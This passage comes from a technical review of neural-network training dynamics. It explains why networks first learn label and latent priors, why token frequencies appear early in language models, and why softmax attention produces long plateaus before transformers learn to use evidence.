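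Liao and Liang attribute the variation to the task itself. Both rules have the same loss on every training document, so minimising the loss doesn't select between them, and the outcome depends on details of the individual run. Two observations support this. Repeating a run with the same seed reproduced its training loss exactly, so numerical noise was not responsible. Doubling the length of the schedule with the same seed changed the sign fraction in one version from 0.35 to 0.91.

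The averages showed a clearer pattern than the individual versions. Over all distances and seeds, the mean sign fraction rose from 0.48 with three repetitions to 0.96 with twelve. It then fell to 0.88 with sixteen, mainly because of one seed. On average, more repetition in the training data seems to make networks more likely to use rarity, but it doesn't determine which rule a particular network learns.

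### What replicated: the time of escape

Before the slower networks learned to look up the right entity, they copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. This shortcut is a case of learning the latent prior. The hidden variable is the position of the answer, the evidence is the question and the earlier statements, and the network copies from one position regardless of the evidence.

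Every statement has four tokens, so the distance from the end to the answer depends only on how many statements follow the last update. If that number is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, a network that always reads the answer from the same position is right at most one time in three. Two networks stuck at this stage with three possible positions had accuracies of 32.55% and 32.53%, close to the maximum of 33.3%. Both came from an extra set of runs with only two repetitions, and most runs in that set never learned to look up the answer. With more possible positions, stuck networks stayed further below their maximum accuracy.

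A positional rule would be enough to explain accuracy near the ceiling, but such accuracy doesn't show that the network is unable to look things up. Liao and Liang tested that ability separately by measuring how well the network predicted repeated values inside the document, where the positional rule doesn't help and the network has to match the entity and attribute. Accuracy on this test was below 5% during the plateau and jumped above 95% when the network escaped it.

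Escape came much sooner with more repetitions, and this result held across seeds. Liao and Liang took the steepest fall in the training loss as the time of escape. Depending on the seed, the average over the five distances was 4,220 to 6,100 steps with three repetitions, 1,740 to 2,660 with five, and 740 to 1,180 with eight. It was about 400 with twelve or more. The order was the same in smaller experiments with 4 and 12 layers instead of 8.

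Individual runs were much less predictable than these averages. With three repetitions and the longest distance, one seed escaped after 3,400 steps and another after 9,600. The replicated finding is that more repetition brings an earlier escape on average, which does not show that the data determine when each run escapes.

Looking up the answer has a much lower loss than copying from a fixed position, so training favours it in every run. Training never favours either recency or rarity over the other, so it makes sense that the choice between those two rules is unstable.

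### Why the stage of training matters

The same edit gave misleading results when Liao and Liang applied it before the escape. At the last test before that point, the sign fraction was below 0.2 in 32 of the 75 runs. These networks could not yet look up the right entity, so they had no rule for choosing between its old and new values, even though such low fractions seem to show a preference for repeated values.

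A possible explanation is that some of the changed statements were at the position the network was copying from. Changing Paris to Rome there would raise the probability of Rome even if the network did not count repetitions. Liao and Liang could not confirm this because they did not know which position each network used.

Testing the network only once it can look up answers removes this error, but the result can still change with further training. One run passed the separate look-up test at step 5,000. Its sign fraction was 0.23 at step 6,000 and 0.34 at step 10,000, then rose to 0.86 at step 12,000 and ended at 0.94. Accuracy was 100% throughout, and the training loss showed no sign of the change. Testing only at step 6,000 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing at the end.

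Accuracy on ordinary test data can hide such differences. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which copies of the same network all scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but between almost 0% and over 90% on data that differed systematically. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied networks that learned to form English questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a rule based on word order. On test sentences where only the structural rule works, networks trained on the same data with 80 different random seeds often split into a group with accuracy near 100% and a group near 0%.

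The average over such runs can be a score that no single run comes close to. If seven runs of the image task reach 90% and three remain at 62%, the mean is 81.6%. Researchers should therefore report the shuffle gap and the scores for each value of z separately for each run, at several points in training.

Liao and Liang's result makes some conclusions about a learned rule more uncertain than others. At q = 0.65, always reading the likelier picture and comparing the digits give different answers on almost a third of the images, so comparing the digits has a clearly lower loss. In the balanced task, always reading the top right and always reading the bottom left have the same loss, as recency and rarity do, so the picture a stuck network reads may differ from seed to seed.

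## Why the prior is learned first

Training moves in small steps, each of which lowers the current loss, so the order of learning depends on which directions are steep at the start. This is why a network can stall on the prior instead of going straight to the solution with the lowest loss. For the label prior p(y), researchers have derived this behavior mathematically in simplified networks and observed it in many real ones. The latent prior p(z) needs a further argument.

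### The pull on an output bias

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a score, w_k · h + b_k, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vector h is the earlier layers' output, w_k is a list of weights, and b_k is a bias, a learned number that is the same for every input.

With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to b_k on a single example is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k if it isn't. Averaged over the training set, this becomes

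∂L/∂b_k = (mean predicted probability of class k) − (frequency of class k)

Training moves each class's bias in the direction that lowers the loss, so the bias rises while the network's average predicted probability for that class is below the class's frequency in the training data.

Suppose class A makes up 65% of the examples and class B 35%, and the untrained network gives both classes 0.5 on every example. The derivative of the loss with respect to each class's output bias is 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15 for A and +0.15 for B, so training raises A's bias and lowers B's at the same rate. The derivatives shrink as the predictions approach the class frequencies, and reach zero when A's probability is 0.65. The difference between the two biases (the log-odds) is then ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the whole training set in every step, the difference reaches 90% of this value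 in about 50 steps. Matching the class frequencies lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.647 nats, and no part of the calculation uses the input.

A weight on an input feature gets the same error signal as the bias, multiplied by the feature's value, so the prior isn't automatically learned first. If h contained a feature equal to +1 on every example of A and −1 on every example of B, the initial gradient for A's weight on that feature would have magnitude 0.5, more than three times that of the bias.

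The evidence loses this advantage when the network has to compute it first. Suppose the two classes are "digits match" and "digits differ", and h contains the two digits separately, coded as +1 and −1. If 1s and 2s are equally common, each digit is +1 as often as −1 within each class, so the gradient contributions to its weight cancel exactly and only the biases change.

### Why the constant part grows fastest

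This process ends at the optimal constant solution, which is the best single output to give for every input. That output equals the label frequencies under cross-entropy loss and the average target under squared error, and for ordinary class labels the average target is also the label frequencies.

The calculation above lets only the biases change during training. Rubruck and Bauer analysed deep linear networks in which all the weights change together. These networks multiply the input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear step in between. They can represent only linear functions, but because the matrices multiply each other, their learning curves have plateaus and sudden rises like those of nonlinear networks. Under some conditions, the curves also have exact formulas.

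In those formulas, learning splits into separate modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the training data connect the two. If the initial weights are small, each mode follows an S-shaped curve that at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s. The network therefore learns strong modes well before weak ones.

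A bias in the first layer is equivalent to an extra input that is always 1. Because all examples share this input, it strengthens the constant mode, which links the average input to the average output. It does not change the differences between examples.

Rubruck and Bauer's task had eight inputs, each with three correct outputs, and some outputs belonged to several inputs. A calculation on a simpler version, which is not in their paper, shows how much a bias strengthens the constant mode. In this version, each input shares one output with three others, shares a second with one neighbour, and has the third to itself. Without a bias, the constant mode has a singular value of √7, or 2.6, the same as the mode that separates the two groups of four. A linear network would then learn the average and the first distinction at the same time, so its outputs would differ between inputs from the beginning.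 With a bias, the constant mode rises to √63, or 7.9, while the other stays at 2.6, so the network learns the average first. In Rubruck and Bauer's simulations, linear networks with biases passed through a stage where they gave the same output for every input, while those without biases learned the task but skipped that stage.

Their theorem generalises this. It concerns two tables of similarities, one between the inputs of every pair of examples and one between the outputs. If all the entries are positive, and if every example has the same total similarity to the whole dataset in each table, the constant mode has the largest singular value. The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, by which a matrix of positive numbers has a single largest eigenvalue, and only its eigenvector has all entries positive. Equal totals make the constant pattern an eigenvector, and its entries are all positive,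 so it must be the leading one. (In the eight-input example some similarities are zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but direct calculation gives the same order.)

The condition of equal totals excludes the 65/35 case, because with one correct class per example, an example of A shares its label with 65% of the data and an example of B with only 35%. Rubruck and Bauer solve one unequal case exactly, in which one of two examples occurs twice as often as the other. To meet the condition, they had to give the rarer example two labels, which they acknowledge looks artificial. For ordinary unequal classes, the argument rests on the output-bias calculation and on experiments.

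The formulas also assume squared error, very small steps and plain gradient descent on the full dataset. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that deep linear networks no longer learn one direction at a time when gradient descent is replaced by a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each weight update before applying it. Simplified attention models also lose the stages they go through under gradient descent. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), gradient descent activates one attention head at a time in such a model, each for the strongest feature not yet learned, with plateaus in between. Changing the optimizer might therefore reduce or remove the constant mode's head start, although the class frequencies would still be the best constant output.

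### Tests in image networks and people

Rubruck and Bauer then trained nonlinear networks, small convolutional ones, on eight classes of MNIST digits with the same hierarchical labels as before. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Early in training, the networks' outputs changed over time but were nearly identical for all images. The average output approached the optimal constant solution before the networks began learning to distinguish the digits.

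The stage also appeared with CIFAR-10 photographs and 40 facial attributes in CelebA. The closest match to the 65/35 calculation was a test with two digit classes, one twice as common as the other. With both squared error and cross-entropy loss, the networks' predictions first moved towards the label frequencies, which temporarily puts the rarer class at a disadvantage.

The convolutional networks still learned the prior first after their biases were removed, which seems to be due to the images. Pixel values in MNIST are never negative and most strokes pass near the centre, so any two digits overlap to some extent. The average image can therefore act as an input that is always 1. In the similarity table for MNIST, one eigenvector dominates, and it is nearly constant.

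To test this, the researchers placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that images of different classes no longer overlapped. Networks without bias terms showed no early move towards the constant solution when trained on this "orthogonal" MNIST. This supports the explanation, but the new layout also made the task easier, because a digit's location now reveals its class. The networks may have left the constant stage sooner for that reason. A test with overlapping images and an equally easy cue would distinguish between the two explanations.

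The human version of the task had eight planets, each with three correct plants. Ten people trained for about an hour a day over three days. They pressed three buttons on each trial and had to repeat it until they got it right. Their score was how often they correctly left out a wrong plant. Early on, this score dropped for the plants that belonged to the most planets, because people chose those plants too often. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learn the same task without such a drop, so the task doesn't make the drop inevitable. But people may choose common answers deliberately when they are unsure, and Rubruck and Bauer acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism in humans.

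### Preferences that exist before training

A network can also favour a class before training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, measured what fraction of a dataset an untrained network assigns to each class. A small convolutional network with tanh activations and average pooling, a common combination, usually split pictures of cats and dogs about evenly. With ReLU activations and max pooling, which are also common, it usually put nearly all of them in one class.

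Before training, a network can give the same output the highest value for almost every image. Each output's average over the dataset depends on the random initial weights, and the effect occurs when these averages are far apart compared with the variation between images. Depth amplifies the effect but doesn't cause it, and how the images are rescaled beforehand can strengthen or weaken it. The effect has also been observed in vision transformers.

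Initial guessing bias resembles a learned prior, but the class it favours depends on the random seed, not the data. Running several seeds and swapping which class is more common, as in the image task, would distinguish the two.

In a balanced dataset with two classes, a network that assigns 90% of the examples to one class can be right at most 60% of the time, so it has to lose its initial bias to do well. In Francazi and colleagues' experiments, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to lose it. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output bias helps to explain how training removes the initial bias. If the mean predicted probability of "dog" is 0.9 and half the pictures show dogs, the derivative for "dog" is 0.4, so training lowers that output bias. The strength of this correction depends on the mean predicted probability rather than on the share of pictures assigned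 to each class. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.51 on every picture assigns all of them to that class, but the derivative is only 0.01.

### Token frequencies first in language models

For a language model, the label is the next token (or a masked one), and the label prior is the frequency of each token. Token frequencies are extremely unequal, so the prior is far more useful than in a balanced image task and is easy to distinguish from a uniform guess.

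In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, on the same books and Wikipedia articles for a million steps. At about 200 points in training, they compared the models' predictions with several reference distributions, including unigram probabilities (token frequencies) and bigram probabilities, which depend only on the adjacent token, or on both neighbours for models that read in both directions. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

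All four models' predictions first moved toward the token frequencies and then away from them. They came closest to the bigram probabilities later, before the models moved on to using more context. The two distributions overlap, so a model that learns only token frequencies also gets closer to the bigram probabilities. But the overlap can't explain why the predictions kept approaching the bigram probabilities after they had begun to move away from the token frequencies.

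The LSTM's predictions of the word "lollipop" show the first stage more strikingly. The word is so rare that a model predicting by frequency gives it less probability than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would. The LSTM's predictions of it first got worse, moving towards the probability implied by its frequency, and only later improved. General progress at the task would not produce this temporary decline.

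Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, changed the test data instead. They generated some text by drawing each token according to its frequency alone, and other text that also preserved the frequencies of adjacent pairs. They then measured the loss on this text at successive stages of training for the Pythia language models, which are transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The Pythia developers had published copies of the models saved throughout training. A model that relies only on token frequencies should do well on the first kind of text, but one that expects real grammar should do worse.

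The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between about 64 and 256 steps, earlier for the text based on single tokens. It then rose until about step 1,000 and later fell again, most clearly in the larger models, probably because they had learned to pick up the statistics of a passage as they processed it. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves.

Both studies left open whether the order is specific to certain architectures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares transformers with Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. The researchers trained six models of each type on the same text in the same order, and added published transformers of up to 12 billion parameters. The analysis covers 1,418 checkpoints,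 each trained on one of two large text collections.

During training, the correlation between the models' log-probabilities for words in real sentences and those from simple counts of word sequences peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to sequences of five. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the newly trained models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. When the influence of word frequency was greatest, a formula with three inputs (the word's frequency, its five-word probability and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities.

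The Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained for only 4,000 steps, so they provide evidence only about early training. Still, the result makes it unlikely that attention causes models to learn frequency first. A more general explanation, such as the pull towards average outputs, fits better. The models also kept giving common words too much probability, even after accounting for five-word probabilities, and the smaller models did so more strongly.

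### Where transformers store the frequencies

If the output biases carry the label prior, initializing them to the right values should let a network skip the first stage. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) tried this with translation transformers in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*. Early in training, their standard models' outputs came to closely match the token frequencies regardless of context, but this took hundreds or thousands of updates. They therefore initialized each output bias to the logarithm of its token's frequency.

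With five random seeds for each condition, these models translated better early in training on five of six datasets, and their final quality was comparable or better on five of six. This is direct evidence that learning the frequencies takes up some of a transformer's training, and that supplying them in advance can save time. The researchers also tried the opposite, penalising outputs close to the token frequencies in the first part of training. The resulting models ended up no better than the standard ones, and some were worse. Forcing a network away from the prior does not seem to be a good substitute for learning the context.

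One finding doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation. When Meister and colleagues started the output biases at zero, the biases hardly changed during training, but the outputs still came to match the frequencies. The transformers must have stored the frequencies elsewhere.

The linear theory allows for this, because any part of h with a non-zero average can act as a constant input, which later weights can turn into a preference for common tokens. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found an example in trained BERT and GPT-2 models. A bias in their final normalisation step, before the output weights, raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. Like the early-layer bias in Rubruck and Bauer's analysis, it adds a constant vector that a later matrix converts into output scores. The study examined only finished models,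 so it doesn't show when in training the bias begins to have this effect.

### When the labels are balanced

In Hoffmann and colleagues' image task, the ten garments are equally common as labels whatever the value of q, so none of this applies directly. When the network assigns all ten garments equal probability, the average gradient on every output bias is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the network's preference has to depend on the input image.

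A linear calculation, which goes beyond the published theorem, suggests why the network would learn this preference before it uses the digits. Suppose a linear network receives the names of the two garments, the two digits and even a ready-made signal for whether the digits match. With squared error, its best prediction gives these inputs the following weights:

| Input | Weight at q = 0.5 | Weight at q = 0.65 |
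|---|---|---|
| top-right garment | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| bottom-left garment | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| either digit | 0 | 0 |
| whether the digits match | 0 | 0 |

The match signal, like the colour of the dot on the cards, helps only in combination with the garments. A linear network can't combine them, so it gives the signal no weight. The latent prior is present in the simple correlations between garments and labels, so the linear network would settle on the partial conditional, with 0.65 on the top-right garment and 0.35 on the other, and stay there. A linear theory can therefore explain how a network learns the prior, but not how it later learns to use the match signal. Sahasrabudhe found the same kind of permanent stall in linear networks on the selector task, where their loss never fell below ln K.

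The gradient that favours the more likely picture has the same form as the gradient on an output bias. Suppose a network already identifies both garments perfectly and gives the top-right one a probability of g and the other 1 − g. On images with two different garments, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the log-odds of g is g − q. At q = 0.65, this derivative is −0.15 when g = 0.5 and again reaches zero at a log-odds of 0.619.

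This pull exists only once the network has some ability to recognise clothing. Before that, both pictures lead to the same uninformative guess, so shifting probability between them changes nothing. A network can learn unequal label frequencies from its first steps, but it can learn the latent prior only while or after it learns to name garments. If the calculation carries over to transformers, their preference for the top-right picture should appear as their recognition of clothing improves.

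The calculation may not carry over exactly to a real transformer, which receives pixels instead of names, trains with cross-entropy loss and uses attention to weight its inputs. The early move to the constant solution has been proved for certain linear networks, and researchers have observed that transformers trained on text learn frequencies first. It is an extrapolation to say that a similar process makes a transformer favour one *position* when the labels are balanced, although the higher plateau at q = 0.65 is consistent with this. The most direct check would be to record the probability the network gives to each of the two garments, starting from the first epochs, for several values of q. The calculation predicts that these probabilities will be in the ratio q to 1 − q before the digits have any effect.

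## Why attention is slow to find the evidence

Once a transformer can name garments, it can lower its loss much further only by using the digits. In the balanced image task, the successful runs took 207 epochs on average to learn to use them. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the delay to softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. Transformers without softmax showed similar plateaus in later experiments, so softmax can't be the whole explanation.

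### Digits present but not compared

To find the right picture, the network has to distinguish the 1s from the 2s, carry that information through its layers, and compare the two digits. Hoffmann and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of the attention heads to see which step had failed. In a run without a Eureka-moment, the probes could identify both digits at every layer. The attention blocks filtered out some of this information, but the residual connections, which add each block's input back to its output, restored it. The probes could not predict at any layer whether the top-right or bottom-left picture counted.

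In a successful run, the probes could read the target's location from every layer with high accuracy. A linear probe can't work out from two separate digits whether they match, so the network had very probably compared them itself, which makes this stronger evidence than most probe results. The digits also appeared in the class token, an extra token that gathers information for the final answer, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the comparison happens there. In the failed run, the class token held more information about the clothing.

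The attention maps fit this account. The successful network attended to the digits in its early layers and mostly to the correct garment in later ones, while the failed network attended only to the clothing.

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values with three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it passes on. In the first layer, the gradients on W_Q and W_K were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those on W_V. At epoch 50, most of the gradient on W_K came from the parts of the image that show clothing. Training was therefore mainly improving how the network recognised clothing, and hardly moved its attention towards the digits.

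### Small weights, small gradients

A short derivation shows how softmax can shrink these gradients. Let s_i be the attention weight on token i, v_i its value vector, and o the output, which is the sum of all the values multiplied by their weights. Raising the score of token i increases its own weight and reduces all the others in proportion, so the output moves towards v_i:

∂o/∂(score of i) = s_i (v_i − o)

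The score here is the input to softmax, after division by the temperature. Raising it by 0.1 moves the output about 0.1% of the way towards v_i if the token's weight is 0.01, and about 3% if the weight is 0.3. For values equally far from the output, the gradient is 30 times smaller at the lower weight. A small change in the score of a low-weight token therefore has little effect on the loss, even if the token's content would be useful.

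Researchers already knew of two extremes in which such gradients vanish. In one, a single token has nearly all the weight, so its value v_i almost equals the output o, and v_i − o is close to zero. In the other, attention is spread evenly over many tokens. The stuck image transformers were in neither state. Most of their attention weights were tiny, but a few were large and fell on the clothing. Over the digits, attention was low and even, a pattern Hoffmann and colleagues call "local uniform attention".

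Suppose each of the four pictures keeps its original size of 28 by 28 pixels and so covers 49 patches. If the two digits together receive 10% of the attention, spread evenly, each of their 98 patches has a weight of about 0.001, so changing the score of any one of them barely changes the output.

The derivation doesn't fully explain the gap the researchers measured between the matrices, because the gradient on a token's value is also proportional to s_i, so low attention weakens what W_V can learn from the digits too. One other cause is that the attention weights sum to 1, so the value gradients add up across tokens, whereas the terms s_i (v_i − o) sum to zero, so the key gradients partly cancel. Another is that the query and key gradients are divided by the temperature, which is 8 by default.

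Small gradients don't always mean slow learning, either. Hoffmann and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If every gradient on a matrix were ten times smaller, AdamW would still change that matrix at about the same speed. But when clothing supplies most of the gradient on W_K, it also determines most of the update, and AdamW can't correct that imbalance. The imbalance between clothing and digits is therefore a more plausible obstacle than the imbalance between matrices.

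### Changing the softmax

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing how attention works during training. The simplest change was to lower the temperature from the default of 8 to 1/3. With raw scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44 at a temperature of 8, but 0.998 and 0.002 at 1/3. In another version, called Heat Treatment, the temperature starts at 1/3 and rises to 8 over the first half of training.

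Hoffmann and colleagues also used NormSoftmax (Jiang, Gu and Pan, 2023), which divides the scores by their measured spread instead of a fixed temperature, unless the spread is larger than the default temperature. This pushes nearly equal scores apart. For the image transformer, they measured the spread by the variance, which greatly enlarges small differences. Scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a variance of 0.01, so dividing by the variance raises their standard deviation to 10, whereas dividing by 8 would reduce it to 0.0125.

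Another intervention left the attention calculation unchanged and rescaled the gradients on W_Q, W_K and W_V to the same overall size. The table shows the results for the main task and for a harder version in which the digit and the garment in each row swap places at random, so the network can't rely on position and has to recognise the digits by their appearance.

| Training method | Main task: runs with a Eureka-moment | Main task: average epoch | No fixed positions: runs with a Eureka-moment |
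|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 | not reported |
| Temperature 8 (default) | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature rising from 1/3 to 8 | 10 of 10 | 74 | 1 of 4 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

The averages again leave out failed runs, which is why a temperature of 40 seems faster than the default. After a Eureka-moment, every method reached 88% to 90% accuracy on the main task, so the changes mostly affected whether and when the network learned to use the digits.

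Chance could easily explain the difference between 7 and 10 successes, but not the difference between epochs 28 and 207. In the learning-rate comparison, NormSoftmax also succeeded in all 36 runs, while the plain transformer succeeded in only 4. How attention turns scores into weights clearly affects how long the plateau lasts.

It is less clear why. Hoffmann and colleagues take the results as confirmation that overly even attention causes the delay, but a lower temperature also makes the scores more sensitive to changes in the query and key weights. The raw scores are divided by the temperature, so going from 8 to 1/3 multiplies the scores by 24 and, for the same attention weights, also multiplies the gradient on each raw score by 24. AdamW would cancel much of the increase in the gradients, but the same small change to W_Q or W_K would still change the score that enters softmax 24 times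 as much. The intervention therefore resembles a higher learning rate for attention alone. A control could lower the temperature while shrinking the initial query and key weights, so that attention starts out equally even, but the paper has no such test.

Rescaling the gradients comes closer to separating the two effects because it doesn't sharpen attention directly. It nearly halved the wait on the main task, so gradient size seems to matter somewhat. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute its failure in the harder version to the remaining imbalance between clothing and digits, which rescaling a whole matrix can't remove. This fits the derivation, but the evidence is weak because, with four runs per method, rescaling's 0 successes can't be distinguished from the single success at a temperature of 1/3, a value the researchers had not tuned for this version.

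### Transfer to text and handwriting

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried NormSoftmax on two tasks closer to ordinary uses of transformers. The first was RoBERTa's masked-word training, where they had already seen plateaus. In a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the sudden drop in the loss came earlier with NormSoftmax.

The other task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. A GPT-2 model received a sequence of labelled characters followed by an unlabelled one, which it had to label. It could memorise each character's label, or it could find a matching character earlier in the sequence and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. The test characters were absent from training, so only copying worked. Over four seeds, the models with NormSoftmax were more accurate on average, and NormSoftmax seemed to prevent runs in which the model learned to copy only weakly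 or not at all.

These results show that the method is useful beyond the artificial images, but they are weaker evidence for the diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues had already found that NormSoftmax speeds up training on image classification and translation. A method that helps in general could make the loss drop sooner without removing a specific obstacle. The paper also gives only one learning rate for RoBERTa, so part of the gain might come from that rate suiting NormSoftmax better.

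### Plateaus without softmax

If softmax caused the plateau, removing it should make the plateau disappear. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention to test this. Linear attention leaves out softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score, so the derivative of the output with respect to a score is v_i, without the factor s_i. A token with a score of zero can therefore still have a large gradient.

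Their one-layer transformers still had long plateaus in the loss. In the task of summing neighbouring inputs, the share of total attention that fell on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of this rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was almost flat, so attention was already improving slowly before the loss suddenly dropped.

To test whether attention caused the delay, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it much longer. They also gave new networks some components from a fully trained one and trained the rest. Networks that started with the trained embeddings and attention weights had no significant plateau. Starting with the trained feedforward layer, which processes each token separately after attention, made little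 difference. Learning where to attend was thus the bottleneck, even without softmax.

The same task took longer to learn with softmax attention than with linear attention, which supports part of Hoffmann and colleagues' account. Softmax may lengthen the plateau, but in this task a plateau occurs even without it. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of attention on a simpler task, copying the previous token. They varied the number of training sequences instead of following one network over time. With softmax, networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences spread their attention evenly. At about 300, the loss dropped abruptly to that of a copying solution. With linear attention, the loss fell early as the networks learned to average over all tokens. It then also levelled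 off, and the copying pattern emerged gradually as the number of sequences rose from about 300 to 800.

In their theory, softmax attention also needs fewer training sequences than linear attention when the sequences are long, though it may not need fewer training steps.

### Values before attention

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives a reason for the slow start. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. A simplified network has to learn the transformation with a weight matrix, and where to attend with one score per position. At the start of training, the matrix is zero and every position has an attention weight of 1/T.

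Two numbers are enough to describe how this network learns. One, w, measures how far the matrix has moved towards the correct transformation. The other, Δa, is the lead of the last position's score over the others. Near the start of training they change approximately as follows:

dw/dt = (1 + Δa) / (T√d)

dΔa/dt = w / (T√d)

At the start w is zero, so the matrix turns every vector into zero and it makes no difference which one the network attends to. The attention scores therefore get no gradient. The matrix gets a weak gradient, because the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the average. By the time w reaches 0.1, Δa is only about 0.005. From then on each speeds up the other, because a better matrix makes it more useful to attend to the right position, and better attention gives the matrix a clearer signal. The result is a long plateau followed by a rapid drop.

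The theory predicts that the wait grows roughly in proportion to T√d, where T is the sequence length and d is the dimension, and simulations matched this closely. Doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the wait, and doubling the dimension makes it about 1.4 times as long. Repeating the relevant vector B times within a sequence divides the wait by about B, which fits Liao and Liang's finding that networks escaped earlier when documents repeated a statement more often.

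The exact scaling doesn't hold for ordinary transformers. When Zucchet and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a version of the task that put the relevant vectors at random, marked positions, doubling the sequence length made the wait before learning about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the dimension made it about 2.4 times as long. Replacing Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, with plain stochastic gradient descent slowed learning considerably.

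A calculation that goes beyond the paper separates the role of softmax from the rest. Suppose the network adjusts its attention weights directly instead of through softmax, again starting at 1/T. If α is the weight on the last position, the equations near the start become

dw/dt = α / √d

dα/dt = w / √d

The matrix still has to learn first, because α doesn't change while w is zero. But the mutual reinforcement is now T times faster, and the wait grows only with the logarithm of T. In this model, softmax explains most of the effect of sequence length. The order of learning arises instead because the output depends on the *product* of attention and values, so neither gets much gradient while the other is uninformative. Real linear attention would be slower than this calculation suggests, because the queries and keys that determine its weights must also be learned. The result still fits Gopalani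 and Hu's observation that plateaus occur with linear attention but last longer with softmax.

The model covers only part of the image task. Its relevant vector is always in the same position, so it describes how a network learns to attend to a fixed position but not how it learns to choose between positions using evidence. In the image task, attention to the digits helps only if later layers compare them and use the result to select a garment. They can learn this only if enough information about both digits reaches them in one place. This mutual dependence could delay learning in the same way, and it would do so at any temperature.

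### Competition from more useful tokens

The derivations so far don't explain why the attention goes to the clothing. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more than others. In an example with three attention heads and three groups, all the heads first attended to the most influential group. By step 300 one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different one.

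Their equations for a simplified version show the same slow start as in Zucchet and colleagues' model. They also show that once a head has nearly all its attention on one position, the softmax factor is close to zero, so its attention hardly moves even when another position would now be more useful. The head's value matrix has to change before its attention can shift.

In the image task, the garments correspond to the influential positions because each is directly linked to the label. A digit on its own has no such link when 1s and 2s are equally common, so it makes sense that the heads would attend to clothing first and then have trouble moving away. If heads compete in this way, having more of them might help. Hoffmann and colleagues' networks with 2, 4 and 6 heads had Eureka-moments in 0, 2 and 3 of 4 runs, respectively. This suggests that more heads help, but the runs are too few to establish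 it.

Zhao and Du (2026) tested competition more directly in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. They trained small transformers on artificial program code, where the network had to find the earlier definition of a variable among frequent symbols such as "=" and ";". They derived the same factor s_i for the gradient on a score. If a frequent symbol's score is 5 higher than the correct token's, the correct token gets less than 1% of the attention, and the gradient on its score is correspondingly small. When they removed the frequent symbols from the data but kept the links between variables, the plateau ended much earlier. Blocking the gradients from those symbols also sped up learning.

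Zhao and Du attribute the plateau to both softmax and a more general competition, in which strong gradients from common patterns outweigh weaker ones. Removing the symbols weakens both effects at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the delay is due to softmax.

### The same comparison learned quickly

Softmax attention can also find evidence quickly. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) tested attention on a task whose label depends on an exclusive-or, which for two bits checks whether they differ, the same kind of comparison as checking whether two digits match. With a learning rate chosen to fit the theory, the softmax heads found the relevant positions within a few epochs in almost all runs. Linear attention took much longer and succeeded in only about half the runs, and a third type of attention mostly failed.

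Removing softmax can also make attention less accurate. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) considers a task where one token holds the answer. It reports that as sequences get longer, the error of linear attention can approach that of a model that ignores the input, while softmax attention can solve the task perfectly at any length. But *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that in one-layer models, the outputs, gradients and training paths of softmax attention approach those of a normalised form of linear attention as the input gets longer. In that setting, softmax is unlikely to cause a delay that linear attention lacks.

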